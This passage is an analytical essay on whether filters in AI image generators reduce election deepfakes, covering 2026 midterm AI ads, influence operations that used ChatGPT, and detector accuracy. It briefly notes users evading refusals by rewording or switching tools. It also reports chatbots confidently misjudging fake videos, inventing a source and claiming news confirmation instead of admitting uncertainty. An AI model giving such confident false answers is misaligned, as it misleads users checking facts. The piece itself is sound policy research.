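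Greene and colleagues did not test open models run in this way, because they thought the average internet user lacked the knowledge or hardware to adapt and run one. But some apps let people use open models without either. StarryAI, the service that blocked none of their 7,200 requests, used an adapted version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL, and its customers did not have to install anything. The developers of such apps can add their own filters, but users can choose apps that don't have them.

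Skilled groups do not always choose the least restricted tool. Greene and colleagues point out that Russia and Iran had been caught using OpenAI's products in influence operations, even though open models were available. Convenience or quality may have outweighed the risk of detection. These advantages will probably shrink as open models improve and run on cheaper computers.

### Why stopping casual users can still help

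A filter that a determined hoaxer can get past may still prevent a lot of hoaxes, because many people won't try very hard. Suppose 1,000 people want a fake picture of ballot fraud, of whom 900 casual users give up after one refusal and 100 determined users try up to ten times. With no filter, all 1,000 get their pictures. With a filter that lets through 20% of attempts, 180 casual users and about 89 determined ones succeed, which cuts the total by 73%.

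The reduction in harm could be much smaller. If a determined user's picture reaches 50 times as many people as a casual user's, perhaps because an organised campaign distributes it, the same filter cuts the total audience by only about 21%. How much it helps to stop casual users therefore depends on who is responsible for most of the deception people see.

Greene and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary users, rather than influence campaigns, are the source of most misleading political content on social media. This supports the case for filtering consumer tools. However, the studies they cite cover Twitter in 2016 and Facebook in 2020, before realistic image generators were widely available, so the share from each source may have changed.

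The example also assumes that casual users stop after a refusal instead of opening another app. If half of the 720 casual users the filter stopped found a service that would make the picture, the reduction would fall from 73% to about 37%. One company's filter therefore does more for the public when its competitors have similar filters than when a popular rival accepts the same request.

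## What political fakes in circulation show

How much a filter protects voters depends partly on which fakes they see and who made them. In the November 2026 US midterms, campaigns and political committees openly published many of them. Sponsors spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to a Poynter report cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

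### Attack ads in the 2026 midterms

By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million. It called this total "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect. The increase from 2024 looks enormous partly because that year's figure was only about $50,000, a number that Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) took from the project.

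Those figures average more than $620,000 per ad. A sponsor with that much to spend can hire actors or a special-effects studio, so a refusal from a consumer tool would be a minor obstacle. The totals also leave out fakes that people posted for free.

Many of the ads were too crude to fool anyone for long. One showed James Fishback, a Republican running for governor of Florida, hosting a party for Iranian leaders who attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Most viewers would presumably take that as an insult, not a recording. Others were more realistic. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, released an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivered some of Talarico's controversial remarks. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, notes that the ad changed some of the wording and omitted some context.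 A filter with a full record of Talarico's speeches would still have had trouble classifying the ad, because the script was based on things he had said.

Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, and they blame this on a patchwork of state laws. Even where a state requires disclosure, people can dispute whether an ad is deceptive or satirical. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an unlabeled AI ad, and the Republican replied that the ad was satire.

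James Talarico, who won his race, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). A conservative nonprofit had been running AI ads against him since at least June (Tuquero, 2026, *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*).

His victory is weak evidence that the ads had no effect. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, so he may have won because it was a good year for Democrats. An ad could also have misled tens of thousands of Texans without changing the result. And campaigns tend to attack opponents who might beat them, so the most deepfaked candidates may already be unusually strong. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

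### False claims from any source

NewsGuard tracked false claims about the midterms whether or not AI was involved. By October 26 it had found 432 appearances of 32 claims on 12 platforms, EconoTimes reported. Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and 17 of the claims started there.

The count of appearances doesn't show how many people saw each claim, because an appearance could be a post with 40 views or one with a million. NewsGuard's tracker also lists 24 national cable news segments, and a few of those may have reached more people than hundreds of posts.

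The number also doesn't show how many of the claims involved AI. A typed rumour that officials had thrown ballots away would count the same as a generated video of it. So we can't use the number to work out how often a generator's filter failed, or whether a better filter would have made any difference.

### Edited footage, actors and props in 2024

PolitiFact found that some of the fakes that went viral before the 2024 US election were AI images and videos, but many were "cheap fakes", authentic footage deceptively edited without AI. One video appeared to show an election worker in Pennsylvania ripping up ballots, but the ballots were fake. The people who made it needed only paper and a camera, though auditors now request this kind of election-process fake from image generators.

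Foreign operations also relied more on actors than on AI. A Russian network called Storm-1516 spread a video in which an actress falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. In September 2024, the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center concluded that AI had not "revolutionized" such operations.

Researchers at Purdue University built a database of political deepfakes and found that satire was the most common purpose, followed by harming someone's reputation and then entertainment. The best-known attempt to mislead voters was a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged others from trying the same thing.

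Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the 2024 elections worldwide. This suggests that AI fakes were a small part of that year's misinformation. But fact-checkers rate only what they notice and choose to examine, and the percentage doesn't reflect how often each item was viewed. A month after reporting the figure, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, so it probably can't produce a comparable American figure for 2026.

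### Two accidental and deliberate hits in 2025

By October 2025, fakes made with consumer tools were reaching large audiences. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that people had shared as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The clips appeared within days of Sora's release and drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to believe them.

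When the same analysts asked Sora on October 14 for a pepper-spray clip involving the National Guard, it refused. OpenAI may have tightened the filter by then, or the people who made the viral clips may have worded their requests differently. Either way, the refusal had no effect on copies that were already circulating.

A month later, a fake photograph appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted over a corruption scandal, in Portugal. It drew more than a million views. The news agency AFP traced the picture to a web developer (RNZ, 2025), who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's Nano Banana and was shocked by how widely people shared it. He then edited his post to say that the image was AI-generated.

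If his account is true, no filter could have detected an intent to deceive, because he had none. A rule against realistic pictures of public figures would have stopped the image. The case also supports applying filters to casual users, since he would have had little reason to look for another tool if Google's had refused.

### Influence operations that OpenAI found

OpenAI publishes reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. One involved Rybar, a Russian network whose accounts OpenAI banned in February 2026, as Kohanets reported in *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked ChatGPT Misuse*. OpenAI rates some of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spread from 1 to 6. Category 2 includes activity on several platforms with no sign that real people picked it up.

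| Operation | Use of ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian, early 2025 | Posts on X | X account had 157 followers; low Category 2 |
| Russian, August 2026 | Posts promoting a fake Israeli think tank | Relatively small audiences |
| Russian, October 2026 ("Dark Clark") | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, audio scripts | Fact-checks and official denials; Category 5 |
| Iranian, October 2026 ("Bogus Bylines") | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

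The think tank case began with AI-generated social media posts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Investigators followed them to a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, notes that the campaign did not depend on dramatic deepfakes. A filter that looked for faked politicians or ballots would have found little to block.

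Dark Clark, a Russian campaign in Latin America, had much more success. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, it ran a research centre through a fabricated person named Mia Clark. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Some of its fake leaks and audio recordings circulated online. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

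Its success may have had little to do with AI. Much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, which gave OpenAI unusual insight into the campaign. The reports exposed activity that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Operators have reason to exaggerate their achievements to their bosses, but the fact-checks and official denials confirm that at least some of the false claims spread.

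The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to journalists they had invented and to write pitches to editors. One outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. The batches of comments the operators posted on social media attracted few likes or replies. Publishing through an outlet with an existing audience evidently worked better than trying to build a new one.

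Dark Clark's forged leaks should have been easier for a filter to detect than the Iranian articles, provided the requests made clear that the documents were fake. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, but the Russian operators used VPNs to disguise their location. The company eventually banned the accounts in both operations. By then, articles by the fake Iranian journalists had been appearing for about 15 months.

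OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own products. For example, it had the scripts for Dark Clark's audio recordings, but the operators could have used an actor or another company's voice software to record them. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to make campaign content. If a group used ChatGPT for its paperwork and an open-weight model for its fake photographs, OpenAI's records would make the operation look almost free of AI images. Its reports also leave out operations it never detected, so they can't show how common such operations are.

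### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

A label can still help after a filter fails, if viewers notice it and know what it means. The Antifa clips carried a moving "Sora" watermark, and many people seem to have believed them anyway. Some viewers may not have known what Sora was.

Someone who is unsure can ask a chatbot. NewsGuard tested this in January 2026 with 20 Sora videos based on false claims. Its analysts asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether AI had generated it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports these results:

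| | Missed without watermark | Missed with watermark | Admitted it could not reliably tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The chatbots were useful mainly when a visible watermark already showed where the video came from. Even then, Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. When given an unmarked video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources had confirmed the event, which could easily have left a user more convinced that it was real.

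OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. But the chatbot rarely disclosed this to users and often gave a confident answer instead.

Gemini recognised all five Google-made images that NewsGuard showed it, even without their visible watermarks, because it could check for Google's invisible SynthID mark. Five images are too few to establish a success rate, and the method did not work on other companies' content. Two months earlier, the check was either unavailable in Google's AI mode or did not work there. NDTV reported that when people asked AI mode about the picture of Elizaldy Co, it described the image as authentic, although Google's own generator had made it.

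People can also remove provenance data by accident. The Decoder's reporter found that Sora's download button kept the metadata identifying a video as AI-made, but right-clicking and saving the same video removed it.

### When detectors call real pictures fake

NewsGuard's Sora test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five specialised detectors on authentic images. The tools labelled these images AI-generated 13.33% of the time overall, and the worst tool did so 40% of the time. If each tool checked the same number of images, the worst one produced about 60% of the false alarms.

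Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, 20 of them AI-made, with a detector that catches every fake but also wrongly flags 13.33% of real pictures. It would flag all 20 fakes and about 131 real pictures, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. Filters have the same problem when hoaxes are rare.

False alarms also help politicians who want to deny real evidence. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Walker that this worries him more than people falling for fakes. In 2024, Trump falsely claimed, with no detector result to support him, that a photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. A false alarm from a well-known detector would have made his claim sound more credible.

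### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and in effect since August 2, 2026, requires companies to help people identify AI-generated content. Providers must put provenance data in the images they generate and offer the public a free detection tool. Unlike the state's failed deepfake laws, the act does not ban deceptive election content.

The law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment enacted on September 30 removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers far more companies, including small ones that may not have planned to build a detector.

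Compliance was poor at first. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

The Brennan Center then checked whether the law had made chatbots better at spotting AI images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, October 2026) reports that it had not. Most of the chatbots did not check for the digital labels the law requires. In the centre's earlier study, some had failed to recognise pictures they had generated themselves.

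A picture of discarded ballots doesn't come with the name of the company whose tool made it, so someone checking it might have to upload it to one company's detector after another. If none recognises it, the picture could still have come from an open-weight model or have lost its provenance data. A chatbot that checked for several companies' marks at once would be much more convenient, but the test suggests that few chatbots check for even one.

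Better chatbots would reach only some voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Labels that appear automatically on social media would reach many more people, but even if everyone read them, they might not undo the damage a fake does. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that an obviously synthetic ad can still leave people with negative feelings about a politician.

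### Do better filters change what voters believe?

One view is that filters make little difference because the effect of a fake depends mostly on who spreads it and who wants to believe it. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters" in 2024. Trump repeatedly claimed, without using AI-generated content, that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote. By October 2024, more than half of Americans said they were worried about noncitizens voting, though a poll can't show how much of that worry came from Trump.

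Other evidence from 2024 supports this view. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth, found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes, and that accounts with large followings used AI less. Similarly, OpenAI said the two operations it exposed in October 2026 resembled operations from before generative AI but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

The opposing view is that researchers have found little harm because they can see little of what circulates. NewsGuard's count doesn't separate AI fakes from other falsehoods, the advertising total is probably too low, and companies report only the misuse they find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, reviewed six social media platforms and concluded that researchers have little or no access to the platforms' AI systems. Researchers may see even less in future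 elections. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that data from this election will help campaigns aim future ads at narrow audiences, and outsiders are less likely to see an ad that only a few thousand people receive.

Daniel Schiff, a Purdue political scientist, gave PolitiFact a different explanation, that bans, detection and public warnings had helped keep harm low in 2024. OpenAI was refusing requests for pictures of candidates at the time. However, PolitiFact's journalists easily got Meta AI to make images supporting the false story about Haitians eating pets, so the safeguards were far from complete. The growth in AI ads after companies relaxed their rules fits Schiff's explanation, but better and cheaper generators would probably have caused much of it anyway.

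The argument that filters matter little is strongest for governments and well-funded campaigns, which can use actors, edited footage or other software. It is weaker for people like the Philippine web developer, who used a popular tool on a whim. Researchers can't see every fake, which is a good reason to doubt any estimate of the total, but it doesn't show that the harm was large. A fake seen by tens of millions of people would probably have attracted fact-checkers. Fakes that fact-checkers missed are more likely to have spread in private messages or local races.

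### Evidence that could settle the question

A random sample of political posts, chosen in proportion to how many people saw them, would show how much of what voters see is AI-generated. Fact-checkers' lists can't do this because they start with posts that somebody found suspicious. Researchers could run the sample through detectors and correct for the detectors' errors:

true AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of AI content caught − false alarm rate)

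Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI images and flags 15% of the sample. If its false alarm rate is 13.33%, the true share of AI images is (15 − 13.33) ÷ (60 − 13.33), or about 3.6%. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the true share is 10%. Because a small error in the false alarm rate can nearly triple the estimate, researchers would need to test the detector on a large number of authentic political pictures before estimating the share.

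If the share of AI fakes turned out to be tiny, there could not be many widely viewed ones going undetected. A large share would not prove that filters matter, however, because hoaxers might have used other material if filters had blocked their requests.

Comparing the fakes in circulation before and after a filter change could provide evidence on that point. Suppose that before OpenAI introduced its cartoon rule, people posted 100 realistic AI fakes of election fraud a week, 40 of them made with ChatGPT. If the number from ChatGPT then fell to 5 and the other 60 stayed the same, the rule would have cut the total by 35%. If fakes from other generators rose to 95, hoaxers would have switched tools. They might also have turned to old photographs with false captions, which researchers would have to count separately.

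Such a comparison is difficult because OpenAI announced the rule two weeks before the vote, when election falsehoods of all kinds were probably becoming more common. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing election scenes with other political fakes that the rule didn't cover. They would also need view counts from the platforms and records from several generators, since no single company has data on both the fakes people made and how many people saw them.

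An experiment could test whether AI pictures change beliefs. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the same false claim on its own, with an old photograph, with a generated picture or with a labelled generated picture, then correct the claim. If the generated picture were no more convincing than the old photograph, blocking it would do little to protect voters from claims that old photographs can illustrate. Filters could matter more for fakes of candidates than for fakes of voting, because old photographs of ballots and queues are easy to find, but a hoaxer is unlikely to find one of a particular candidate taking a bribe.
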